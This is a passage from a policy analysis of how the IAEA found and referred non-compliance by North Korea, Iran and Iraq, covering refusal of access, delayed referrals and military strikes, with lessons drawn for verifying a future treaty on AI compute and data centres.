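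The first finding rested on breaches of duties concerning access. Blix's report, as the IAEA published it, listed the articles that North Korea was breaching: the general duty to cooperate, the duties to allow special inspections and ad hoc inspections (which check a first declaration), and the duty to act when the Board calls something urgent. Blix thought that the samples pointed to undeclared plutonium and told the Council that this was worrying, but neither he nor the Board claimed to know that North Korea had used any for a weapon.

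Because the Board made both findings together, it never had to decide whether being unable to verify would have been enough alone. Findlay suspects that it was "covering all bases". An AI regime could easily face that harder question, as with the operator that lost its logs to a storage failure. The operator has not refused the inspectors anything, and GOV/2645 offers no precedent for withdrawing its certification.

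### The argument from refusal

The case for treating refusal as a breach rests on four premises:

1. The state promised to let inspectors check its conduct, as well as promising not to do the forbidden thing.
2. The inspectors have evidence that gives them a reason to look in a particular place, and the agreement entitles them to ask.
3. The state has had a fair chance to settle the question in some other way, and has not done so.
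4. It still refuses.

If these conditions hold, the state has broken a promise, whatever inspectors would have found. Carlson reaches the same conclusion from treaty law. He argues that a state commits a material breach when it frustrates the working of its safeguards agreement, and that the agency does not need to make a finding on diversion. This is persuasive, because otherwise a state that was hiding diversion could avoid a finding of breach by refusing inspectors access.

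North Korea's case fits the premises fairly well. It had accepted inspection of all its nuclear material. The agency's own samples had cast doubt on the declaration, and the agency spent about nine months asking for an explanation before the Board made its finding. The third premise is the most open to dispute, since North Korea kept offering to talk and supplied some more data. But only samples from the waste sites were likely to resolve the mismatch, and North Korea offered no substitute for them.

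To establish that the state committed the underlying violation, the argument also needs the premise that innocent states rarely refuse. Suppose a guilty state would refuse 90% of the time and an innocent state with military secrets 30% of the time. For a government that initially thought guilt and innocence equally likely, a refusal would raise the probability of guilt to 75%. If innocent states would refuse only 5% of the time, it would rise to about 95%. There are too few cases on record to estimate how often innocent states refuse, so a regime would be safer recording a refusal as a procedural violation without presuming a substantive one.

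That distinction matters in practice because a state can remedy a breach of access by letting inspectors in, as GOV/2645 called for. It is harder to answer an accusation by inspectors of building a bomb, because the state must then show that something does not exist.

### Military secrets and other innocent reasons

North Korea gave its reasons in its withdrawal statement of 12 March. It said the two sites were military and had nothing to do with nuclear work, and that the request relied on intelligence "fabricated by the United States", with which it was still formally at war. It argued that if it gave way, the Americans would demand "one military site today and another tomorrow" until they had seen everything. It also complained that nobody was inspecting American nuclear bases in South Korea.

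Some of North Korea's objections deserve to be taken seriously. A country that expects to be bombed has good reason to keep foreigners away from its military buildings, and it would hide some of those buildings under trees even if they contained no nuclear waste. The agency's suspicions could also be wrong, as they were about one of the two sites its officials visited in September. If inspectors visit every site that a rival country picks out from satellite images, the rival can use inspections to expose its enemy's defences.

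The agency could answer the point about intelligence because its own samples had raised the doubt before it asked about the hidden storey, and the images only suggested where the missing waste might be. On military secrecy, Blix said he was interested only in the space under the building's floor. Military equipment could not exempt a site from inspection, but he was ready to discuss ways to protect the equipment, as long as inspectors could still take their samples.

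An offer like this, usually called managed access, makes a later refusal stronger evidence of a violation. A government protecting a radar set can accept covered equipment and a fixed route to the basement, but one hiding reprocessing waste can't, because the sample would expose the waste. In the example above, a good offer lowers the proportion of innocent states that still refuse. North Korea would not discuss any version of a special inspection, which is hard to explain by military secrecy alone. Still, Blix had offered only to discuss arrangements. A detailed plan saying which rooms inspectors would enter, and what would be covered first, would have been a better test.

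A state may also have good reasons to delay access. Carlson gives the example of a major safety problem, which could justify closing a site for a limited time if the state helps inspectors find another way to do their work. As of 2022, no state had invoked the provision for this purpose. North Korea might have had a reasonable case for postponing the visit until after Team Spirit if it had set a date. Instead, it announced that it was leaving the treaty.

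An AI data centre would raise the same difficulty if an intelligence agency rented part of it. Inspectors might need to test the chips in that part without reading the data on them, and negotiators should agree on a way to do this before anyone has a reason to refuse access.

### A year of partial access

The Security Council first responded on 8 April with a statement expressing concern. On 11 May it adopted Resolution 825 by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining, according to a history hosted by the United Nations. The resolution called on North Korea to comply with its safeguards agreement and asked Blix to keep consulting. It imposed no penalty and set no deadline. Findlay attributes the mild wording to Chinese opposition.

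North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect. This kept the safeguards agreement in force but did not give inspectors access to the two sites. Blix described the inspections and talks from May to September in a report circulated as the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993). Inspectors had serviced their surveillance equipment in May, but in August North Korea let them do only part of the work they had come for. Talks in Pyongyang in September made no progress on the inconsistencies.

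By then North Korea had developed a justification for allowing only partial access. Because it had only suspended its withdrawal, it claimed a special status under which it owed inspectors only the access they needed to keep their existing records continuous. In a document circulated by the UN Security Council (1994), it cited a message from the chief American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, as evidence that Washington accepted this. The arrangement suited North Korea because the agency could watch for new diversion but could not investigate what had happened before 1992, the subject of the dispute.

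### The refuelling of May 1994

The reactor's fuel rods also held a record of how long they had been in use. If inspectors knew where in the core each rod had been, they could work out whether North Korea had replaced the fuel earlier. An undeclared earlier load would have been a likely source of undeclared plutonium.

In May 1994 North Korea began to unload the reactor without letting inspectors select and set aside the rods they needed. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that almost half the fuel was out by late May, and that a European envoy thought the agency had about five days left to reach an agreement. On 30 May the UN Security Council (1994) issued a statement warning that the chance to preserve the rods for measurement would soon be gone, but it attached no penalty.

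North Korea denied that it was destroying anything. On 27 May it had presented a method that it said would keep later measurements possible, in a document published by the IAEA (1994). When Blix concluded in early June that the opportunity had been lost, a North Korean official accused him of "a hasty conclusion", in a telex also released by the IAEA (1994). Such a technical disagreement can't be settled once the disputed procedure has been carried out, so the state should have to stop until the inspectors agree that its method preserves what they need. The equivalent in an AI agreement would be a ban on deleting logs or wiping chips while an inquiry is open.

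On 10 June the Board found that North Korea was "continuing to widen its non-compliance" and suspended the agency's technical assistance, apart from medical projects. North Korea left the agency three days later.

### The strike plan and the Agreed Framework

Washington was preparing a much more forceful response, as William Perry, Secretary of Defense during the crisis, and Ashton Carter, one of his assistant secretaries, recounted in the Washington Post in 2002. The Pentagon had a detailed plan to destroy the Yongbyon facilities with precision-guided bombs and was confident that it could do so without spreading radioactivity. But a North Korean attack on the South seemed likely to follow. The allies expected to win the war, but only after thousands of American and tens of thousands of South Korean soldiers had died.

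A strike would have stopped Yongbyon from producing more plutonium, but it would not have shown how much North Korea had already separated, which was the question that started the dispute. Any separated plutonium would have fitted in a small box, possibly kept somewhere else, and bombing might have buried the waste that could have shown how much there was. Uncertainty about that amount was still part of the justification for a plan aimed at future production.

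President Clinton never ordered the attack. In mid-June, while Clinton's advisers were considering reinforcements for South Korea, former President Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang, where Kim Il Sung agreed to freeze the programme and negotiate. It is hard to tell how much the threat of force contributed, since sanctions were also under discussion and Kim had his own reasons to want a deal.

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea froze five facilities under IAEA monitoring, and in return the United States promised fuel oil, two modern power reactors and more normal relations. The agreement postponed the special inspection. North Korea did not have to satisfy the IAEA that it was in full compliance until it was due to receive key parts for the new reactors, which was years away. According to Findlay, Mohamed ElBaradei, who later succeeded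 Blix, complained that this left North Korea in an automatic state of non-compliance. Technical talks continued until November 2001 without resolving the original inconsistencies.

The freeze was a partial success. It kept the known plutonium plants idle for about eight years, which no resolution of the Board or the Council had achieved. But the formal finding of non-compliance stood for all that time while North Korea received fuel oil.

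### Uranium, expulsion and a second referral

The Framework broke down over uranium enrichment, a different route to the bomb. In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korea had admitted to having an enrichment programme. The IAEA had not discovered the programme and could not check the claim. On 29 November its Board adopted a carefully conditional resolution, without a vote, saying that an undeclared enrichment programme "would constitute a violation" of North Korea's commitments. The Board also asked North Korea to help clear the matter up.

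In December 2002 North Korea told the inspectors to leave. In January 2003 it declared that its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty would take effect on the 11th, arguing that only one day had remained in the notice period when it suspended its original notice. On 12 February the Board adopted resolution GOV/2003/14, in which it found North Korea in further non-compliance, treated the safeguards agreement as still binding and reported the case to the Security Council again. With the inspectors gone, the agency had even less chance of proving diversion than in 1993, but North Korea's breach of its obligation to give access was clearer.

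ElBaradei said that North Korea's "chronic non-compliance" had "backed the agency into a corner", according to PBS NewsHour's *IAEA Sends North Korea Nuclear Issue to U.N. Security Council* (2003). He called for zero tolerance towards states that defied safeguards, but added that he expected neither sanctions nor military action. The Council could not agree on a course of action. North Korea had said it would regard sanctions as a declaration of war.

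On 9 October 2006 North Korea announced that it had tested a nuclear device, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions five days later. The test proved that North Korea had put nuclear material into an explosive, but it did not settle what had happened before 1992. North Korea had already said that it had reprocessed the fuel unloaded in 1994, so the plutonium could have come from that fuel.

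| Date | Step | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 May 1992 | North Korea submits its first declaration | |
| July 1992 | Inconsistencies begin to emerge | About 2 months |
| 9 February 1993 | Blix requests a special inspection | About 7 months |
| 25 February 1993 | Board calls access essential and urgent | 16 days |
| 12 March 1993 | North Korea announces its withdrawal from the treaty | 15 days |
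| 1 April 1993 | Board finds non-compliance | 20 days |
| 11 May 1993 | Security Council adopts Resolution 825 | 40 days |
| 10 June 1994 | Board suspends assistance after the refuelling | 13 months |
| 21 October 1994 | Agreed Framework | 4 months |
| October 2002 | United States announces the uranium programme | 8 years |
| December 2002 | North Korea expels the inspectors | About 2 months |
| 12 February 2003 | Board refers the case again | Less than 2 months |
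| 9 October 2006 | Nuclear test | Nearly 3 years 8 months |
| 14 October 2006 | Security Council imposes sanctions | 5 days |

The inspectors found the problem within about two months of receiving the declaration, and the Board made its finding 51 days after the formal request for access. The first sanctions came thirteen and a half years after that finding. Better samples or sharper satellite images would have done little to shorten the delay, because the Council already had a formal finding and its members disagreed about how to respond. China did not want to coerce North Korea, and any government that did had to consider the risk of a war in which North Korean artillery could hit Seoul.

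The finding by itself did not make North Korea more open either. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal after the Board demanded access but before the Board had found any breach, so the inquiry alone was enough to prompt it to start leaving the treaty. The treaty allowed it to leave on three months' notice with the questions unanswered. An AI agreement that allowed the same would give a violator far more time than it needed. At 14 hours a run, the invented data centre could complete about 150 training runs at the draft treaty's limit before a three-month notice ran out.

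## Finding non-compliance and reporting it to the Security Council: Iran

In April 1993 the IAEA's Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council in a single resolution. With Iran, the Board has twice taken the two steps separately. It reported its 2005 finding after 133 days and its 2025 finding after 454 days. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the day after the 2025 finding.

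The delays make it easier to distinguish four steps that people often conflate: the Director General's technical report, the Board's finding of non-compliance, the Board's referral of that finding to the Security Council, and any action the Council then takes. Technical staff control only the report. Governments decide when the other three happen, and in Iran's case they used the timing as leverage.

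### From Natanz to the finding of September 2005

On 14 August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, to a few per cent for most power reactors and to about 90% for weapons. Building the Natanz plant in secret was not necessarily a breach, because the rule that then applied to Iran normally required a state to send the IAEA a plant's design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 2003 Iran accepted a stricter rule, modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to declare a plant as soon as it decides to build one.

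The breaches emerged once inspectors started asking questions. In June 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's Director General, reported that Iran had failed to declare uranium it imported in 1991. His report of 10 November 2003, GOV/2003/75, listed many more failures, including undeclared enrichment experiments and the separation of a small amount of plutonium. ElBaradei wrote that he had no evidence so far linking the undeclared work to a weapons programme, but that because Iran had hidden so much, he would need time before he could conclude that its programme was entirely peaceful. He left the Board to decide whether the failures and breaches constituted non-compliance.

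The Board put off that decision, mainly because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran. In October 2003 Iran promised their foreign ministers to suspend enrichment and sign an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more sites and information than the standard agreement does. By August 2005 the Board had adopted seven resolutions on Iran, based on its list in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005), and had not found Iran non-compliant in any of them.

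The talks stalled over what should follow the suspension. According to Langenbach's brief for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Europeans wanted "objective guarantees" that Iran would not misuse its programme, and urged it to eventually give up enrichment. Iran insisted on its right to peaceful nuclear energy. In August 2005 it restarted a plant at Isfahan that turns uranium into the gas used for enrichment, and the Europeans stopped delaying a report to the Security Council.

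On 24 September the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions (IAEA, *Board of Governors Vote Tally*, 2005). Venezuela voted against, and Russia and China abstained. In the resolution, GOV/2005/77, the Board based its finding on the "many failures and breaches" that ElBaradei had detailed in GOV/2003/75, which it had known about for 22 months. Since that report, Iran had also restarted its Isfahan plant, which broke its promise to the Europeans but not its safeguards agreement. The Board also said that the lack of confidence in Iran's intentions raised questions for the Security Council, and that it would decide later when to report and what to include.

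ElBaradei told reporters that day that the international community had "sent a message to Iran" about the pace of its cooperation, according to the IAEA's *Transcript of the Director General´s Press Statement on Iran* (2005). This was an odd description of a legal verdict on past conduct, but it probably explains accurately why governments voted as they did. Iran's Foreign Ministry blamed pressure from "certain powers" and cited the divided vote as proof that there was no consensus.

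### The referral of 2006, and whether the delay was worth it

In January 2006 Iran removed the agency's seals at Natanz and resumed enrichment research. On 4 February the Board adopted GOV/2006/14, which asked ElBaradei to send its reports and resolutions on Iran to the Security Council. The vote was 27 to 3 (Cuba, Syria and Venezuela), with 5 abstentions, and Russia and China voted in favour this time. In retaliation, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, so inspectors lost the wider access it had given them since December 2003.

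The Council began with a statement in March calling on Iran to suspend enrichment again. On 31 July it made the suspension legally binding in Resolution 1696, which passed by 14 votes to 1, with Qatar against. Iran kept enriching, and on 23 December the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1737, which banned trade with Iran in sensitive nuclear and missile technology and froze the assets of people and companies involved in the programme. These sanctions came four years and four months after the exile group's disclosure.

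Delaying the finding had some benefits. Iran suspended uranium enrichment at Natanz for about two years, and inspectors used the Additional Protocol to learn much more about its past nuclear work. The delay also gave Russia and China time to accept action against Iran, and without their agreement there would have been no sanctions. European governments had reason to fear that a quick finding might lead to another war, because the United States had invaded Iraq over weapons programmes in March 2003.

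But Article XII.C makes no exception for negotiations. The facts already supported a finding of non-compliance, and by withholding it, the Board made Iran's compliance record something to bargain over. Iran also didn't stop all the work. Hassan Rouhani, its chief negotiator, later told an Iranian audience that technicians had been installing equipment at Isfahan while he talked to the Europeans. The Board was also inconsistent. In March 2004 it found Libya in non-compliance and reported it to the Council, even though Libya had disclosed its secret work voluntarily. Iran had hidden its own work for years and still faced no finding.

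The Board could have kept most of the benefits by making the finding in November 2003 and delaying only the referral, for which the Statute sets no deadline. The Europeans would still have had something to offer Iran, and the Board would not have had to treat an established breach as an open question. An AI regime could likewise announce quickly what its inspectors had established and negotiate over the consequences. But a rival could use the announcement to justify an attack, as many people believe happened in 2025.

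### Uranium traces and the finding of June 2025

Iran expanded enrichment despite the sanctions. In 2015 it accepted limits in a deal with six powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. The Security Council lifted the sanctions and set up a procedure for restoring them. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran then exceeded the limits step by step. By 2025 it was enriching uranium to 60%, which no other state without nuclear weapons was doing.

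Yet the June 2025 finding was mainly about much older work. In 2019 and 2020 inspectors visited three undeclared locations, Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, and found man-made uranium particles at each. On 9 June 2025 Director General Rafael Grossi told the Board that Iran had either not answered the agency's questions or given answers that were not technically credible, and that it had tried to "sanitize" the sites (IAEA 2025). The agency concluded that these locations, and possibly others, had belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s.

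Inspectors also thought that Iran had kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018 and then moved it to an unknown location. They also couldn't account for some uranium from uranium-metal experiments at a Tehran laboratory between 1995 and 2000. It might have been used up or mixed into declared stock, or it might still have been outside safeguards.

On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions and two members not voting, as Asia Business Daily's *IAEA Adopts Resolution on Iran's Failure to Fulfill Nuclear Inspection Obligations* reports. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. The resolution, GOV/2025/38, appears in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) and contains three findings:

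- Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities constituted non-compliance.
- Under paragraph 19, the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" to weapons.
- Because Grossi could not give an assurance that the programme was exclusively peaceful, there were questions within the Security Council's competence.

The Board then put off the referral in almost the same words as in 2005, saying it would address "the timing and content of the report" later. It also expressed support for the talks then under way between Iran and the United States.

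The Board noted Grossi's serious concern about Iran's uranium enriched to 60%, but did not base its finding of non-compliance on it. Iran had declared the uranium, and inspectors had been measuring it. Although this material alarmed other governments most, enriching it to 60% did not break the rules, because a safeguards agreement sets no ceiling on enrichment.

### What the agency had concluded about a weapon

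In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had carried out coordinated work relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and found no credible signs of such work after 2009. Grossi's report of 31 May 2025 added detail about the old programme but found no credible indications of an ongoing programme of that kind. The Board left this finding out of its resolution.

After the strikes began, Grossi repeated the point in public. When Sky News asked him about the claim that Iran was building a nuclear weapon, he replied, "We have not said that," according to LaPresse (2025). He still called enrichment to 60% a cause for concern. The agency's position was therefore that Iran had hidden past work, that its current programme might or might not be peaceful, and that the agency had no proof of a present effort to build a bomb.

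Both Israel and Iran misdescribed this position. Israel's Foreign Ministry said the resolution confirmed a "systematic clandestine nuclear weapons programme", which the Board had not found. Grossi had reported that Iran failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three locations, but Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board that Grossi's report reaffirmed there was no evidence of non-compliance, in a statement published by Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026).

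### Did the finding give cover for the strikes?

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran, if not stopped, could produce a nuclear weapon "in a very short time", as quoted in World Nuclear News' *IAEA warns nuclear non-proliferation regime 'is on the line'*. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the fighting ended two days later.

Rudaw reported that Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said Grossi had "paved the way" for Israel. An opinion article in Common Dreams accuses Grossi of letting the United States and Israel use the IAEA "to manufacture a pretext for war".

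It is hard to show that the finding caused the attack. Israel could not have prepared a campaign on that scale overnight, and President Trump's sixty-day deadline for a nuclear deal had just run out, which explains the timing at least as well. Al Jazeera's *Why Iran conflict has raised new questions about IAEA’s credibility* notes that Israel did not cite the resolution as its justification, but also quotes Israel's Foreign Ministry welcoming the vote as "a necessary and overdue step". The finding probably did help Israel defend the strikes in public.

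In an AI regime, the body that makes a finding could reduce this danger by also stating in the finding what the inspectors have not established. For instance, if an operator refuses to hand over its logs, the finding could add that nobody has evidence of a training run above the limit. A government determined to attack would ignore that sentence, but its allies and legislature could quote it to argue against an attack.

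### What the strikes did to the uranium accounts

The IAEA stopped verification in Iran when the attacks began and by the end of June 2025 had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. Its last figures for the uranium stock therefore give the amount as of 13 June 2025. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report by Grossi dated 4 June 2026, puts the total at 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, of which 440.9 kg was enriched up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of that, and the agency estimated the other 8 kg from operating records and other information.

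The 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten times the agency's significant quantity of 25 kg for highly enriched uranium. Iran had already done most of the enrichment work needed to reach the usual weapons grade. Under the agency's guidelines, inspectors should check such material every month, but by November 2025 they had had no access to it for five months (Reuters, 2025).

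The agency now says it has lost "continuity of knowledge" over the declared material at the damaged sites. Inspectors normally weigh each container once, seal it and film it. On later visits, an intact seal lets them rely on the old measurement instead of weighing the container again. If nobody can check the seals or the footage for a year, the old measurement no longer establishes what is there, and inspectors have to find and measure everything again.

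Even a complete recount might not show whether Iran diverted any uranium. If inspectors returned and found 400 kg, the missing 40.9 kg would contain about 24.5 kg of uranium-235, almost exactly one significant quantity. Before the war, a shortfall of that size would have pointed strongly to diversion. Now inspectors may never be able to tell whether the gas escaped from a ruptured cylinder, the cylinder is under rubble, or someone drove it away before the bombs fell.

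The strikes also interrupted the search for new sites. The agency had planned to examine a new enrichment plant at Isfahan in June 2025 but cancelled the visit that month. A year later it still did not know exactly where the plant was. Iran had also stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60% in tunnels at Isfahan. In February 2026 the agency saw vehicles moving regularly around the tunnel entrance and asked for access. Iran replied that the tunnels and the new plant had both been attacked illegally.

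The bombing did physical damage that inspections could not have done. *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that he had no evidence of repairs at the damaged facilities. That is evidence of a setback at the known sites, but a state with enough enriched uranium could continue at a small hidden one, and the strikes made the uranium harder to trace. The Pentagon's 1994 plan to bomb Yongbyon had the same weakness.

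An attack on a certified data centre could be just as bad for the accounts. If a fire destroyed 20,000 of its 50,000 chips, the operator could also report as destroyed a thousand chips it had moved out earlier. The fire might also destroy the logs, while a copy of the trained model survived elsewhere.

Force also gives the target a better excuse for refusing access. Iran wrote to the agency in February 2026 that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable" and would conflict with its essential security. This argument has some merit. Inspectors who locate the surviving uranium have to report on it, and Iran could expect its enemies to use anything they learned to choose the next targets. Suppose that 90% of guilty states would refuse access after being bombed, and that 80% of innocent ones would too. A government that initially put the chance of guilt at 50%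 would raise its estimate only to 53% after a refusal. In the earlier peacetime example, where 30% of innocent states refused, a refusal raised the estimate to 75%.

The agency counted 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities as undamaged by the June 2025 attacks. Iran let inspectors into only one of them, the Bushehr power station, during the period covered by Grossi's June 2026 report. Bomb damage can't explain why the other undamaged facilities stayed closed to inspectors, although a continuing war might.

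### Sanctions returned before the referral

On 28 August 2025, Britain, France and Germany cited Iran's violations of the 2015 deal and triggered "snapback", which restores the old UN sanctions after 30 days unless the Security Council votes to keep them lifted. On 26 September the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to wait six more months, and on 28 September the resolutions of 2006 to 2010 came back into force (Arms Control Association, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*).

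The sanctions returned almost a year before the Board made its referral. Snapback concerned a different question, whether Iran had kept to the limits of the 2015 deal. A state could exceed those limits while declaring all its nuclear material to inspectors, or stay within them while hiding material elsewhere.

Russia and China deny that the sanctions lawfully returned. At a Council meeting in 2026, recorded in the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*, Britain answered that the process had finished on 28 September 2025 and that the old resolutions were in force again. The disagreement affects what the IAEA's inspectors must check. The old resolutions require Iran to suspend all enrichment and the IAEA to verify the suspension. If those resolutions are not in force, Iran has to do only what its safeguards agreement requires.

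Snapback also disrupted a fragile inspection deal. On 9 September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, had signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could resume. Iran said it would suspend the agreement when the sanctions returned. It formally cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution demanding information about the uranium (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

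Iran had also dropped the Additional Protocol after the 2006 referral. But inspectors did not regain access when the Board held back from another referral. The Board made none in September or November 2025, or in March 2026, and Iran kept the bombed sites closed throughout.

### A second war, and what the Board decided in June 2026

Grossi attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA stopped verification for a second time. By the end of March satellite images showed damage to entrance buildings at Natanz and to a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor, and severe damage to the heavy-water plant at Khondab. Inspectors returned to Bushehr at the start of June. Strikes were still going on in September.

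On 10 June the Board adopted another resolution, GOV/2026/40, by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. In the text published by the IAEA, the Board "recalls" that Iran's failures over undeclared locations constitute non-compliance, and cites its decision of June 2025. It regrets that Iran has not put things right, "including" by giving access to the declared uranium. The Board does not use the word "finds" in its own decisions, and the sponsors later described the resolution as recalling the 2025 finding. This contradicts the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), which dates the finding of non-compliance to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to open the bombed sites.

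The date of the Board's finding matters because Iran's Foreign Ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, argued that the supposed violations resulted from the attacks, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). The Board made its finding the day before the first attack, and it concerned uranium traces that inspectors had been asking about for years, so the attacks cannot explain it. Baghaei's argument would be a serious objection to a finding based on closed sites in a war zone. The complaint about access to the 60% uranium, which now worries governments most, did arise after the strikes. The Board added it to an existing breach without deciding whether it would have been a breach by itself.

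### The referral of 9 September 2026

The Board finally referred Iran in resolution GOV/2026/61, adopted by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Board asked Grossi to send this resolution, the two earlier ones and his latest report to the Security Council and the General Assembly.

The IAEA's Statute requires a simple majority of Board members present and voting, except on the budget and any categories of question that the Board itself adds, which need two-thirds. The IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* also require two-thirds for the appointment of the Director General and some procedural matters, but not for findings or referrals. Abstentions don't count as votes, so 14 of the 26 votes cast in September 2026 would have been enough. FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), a brief from an American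 think tank, mistakenly states that such a resolution needs two-thirds of the 35-member Board. The referral would have failed under that rule, which requires 24 votes.

| Act | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Main technical report | 10 November 2003 | 31 May 2025 |
| Finding | 24 September 2005: 22–1, 12 abstaining (22 months later) | 12 June 2025: 19–3, 11 abstaining (12 days later) |
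| Referral | 4 February 2006: 27–3, 5 abstaining (133 days later) | 9 September 2026: 23–3, 8 abstaining (454 days later) |
| Council demand | 31 July 2006: 14–1 (177 days later) | No new demand reported by 5 December 2026 |
| UN sanctions | 23 December 2006: 15–0 (145 days later) | Back on 28 September 2025 through snapback, before the referral; Russia and China dispute this |

The four sponsors, the United States, Britain, France and Germany, said the Statute required the Board to report Iran to the Council. Their joint statement, published as the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), called the report a "mandatory obligation". It also listed the meetings, from June 2025 to June 2026, at which the Board had delayed the report to give Iran more time. Iran had responded to the latest delay by giving inspectors no access to any nuclear facility, and the sponsors concluded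 that more time was unlikely to change anything.

The governments that called the report mandatory were right about the law, but they had helped to delay it for fifteen months, which shows how little a duty achieves without a deadline. This delay was also harder to defend than the one in 2003–05, when Iran had suspended enrichment and given inspectors wider access in return. After June 2025, the Board had no working inspection deal for most of the time it waited. It may have hoped to help the diplomacy, which the February attacks then interrupted.

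Russia, China and Iran said in a joint statement that the referral had no legal basis and would politicise a technical matter. The first claim is weak, because under the Statute the Board "shall" report non-compliance, and the Board had found it. The second is harder to dismiss, because one of the four sponsors was at war with Iran and the Statute did not require the Board to act in September rather than in June. Najafi added that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible".

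The referral gave the Council little new information, because Grossi had been sending his reports to the Council and the Board at the same time since November 2025. It changed the formal status of the case, but few people expected that to matter much because Russia and China hold vetoes. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the resolution "an exercise in futility" in an interview (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*).

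### The Council divided

The Council's sanctions committee was already paralysed when the referral arrived, according to Kossaify's *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026). On 17 September, Russia and China vetoed an American-backed resolution on the mandate of the panel of experts that would monitor the sanctions. A vote to renew an expert panel is normally a minor matter, but this one would have implied that the sanctions existed. The General Assembly debated the veto on 1 October, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026), but the Assembly cannot overturn it.

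Russia and China backed the referral in 2006, and the Council adopted sanctions within eleven months. In 2026 they voted against the referral and denied that the old sanctions were in force. The 2025 finding was no weaker than the 2005 one and, if anything, was broader, because the Board had added a formal statement that it could not rule out diversion. But relations between the permanent members had changed, and so had the situation in Iran. The United States, one of the states demanding access, had been bombing the country alongside Israel.

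When the Council met on 27 October, Russia disputed the legality of the meeting and China criticised American policy, according to Iranian state television (Press TV, *China slams US policy on Iran*, 2026). Grossi asked for immediate access, which he called "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, had said in September that his country was willing to accept verification, but only as part of a diplomatic agreement.

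The four sponsors tried again at the Board's meeting on 19 November, accusing Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Seventeen months after the first strikes, inspectors had still not entered the sites bombed in June 2025.

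## Unaccounted for is not the same as present: Iraq and the burden of proof

Inspectors in Iran lost their access once the bombing began, whereas inspectors in Iraq in early 2003 could enter almost any building without notice. They found no stockpile of banned weapons, but the United States, Britain and a few allies invaded in March anyway. Their case for war relied heavily on weapons that Iraq had made before 1991 and could not prove it had destroyed.

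### Weapons destroyed without witnesses

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear programme and any missile that could fly more than 150 km, under international supervision. The IAEA oversaw nuclear disarmament, and a new inspectorate, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), oversaw the rest. Iraq declared part of its arsenal. By its own later account, it secretly destroyed much of what it had not declared that summer, with no inspectors present.

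In 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which Hans Blix led after leaving the IAEA. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) reports Iraq's claim that Hussein Kamal, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and head of the weapons industry, ordered the weapons destroyed. Iraq said it had wanted to remove items that would "complicate matters and prolong the process", but destroying them made the process more complicated and longer. Iraq said it had also destroyed most of the records, so inspectors spent years trying to work out how much had been destroyed and when.

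The most quoted gap came from comparing two Iraqi documents. In 1998 an UNSCOM inspector found one of them in a safe at air force headquarters. Iraqi officials took it from her and handed it over four years later. According to this document, the air force dropped 13,000 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but Iraq had declared using 19,500. The other 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Blix (2003), in *The Security Council, 27 January 2003*, said that without evidence to the contrary, "we must assume that these quantities are now unaccounted for".

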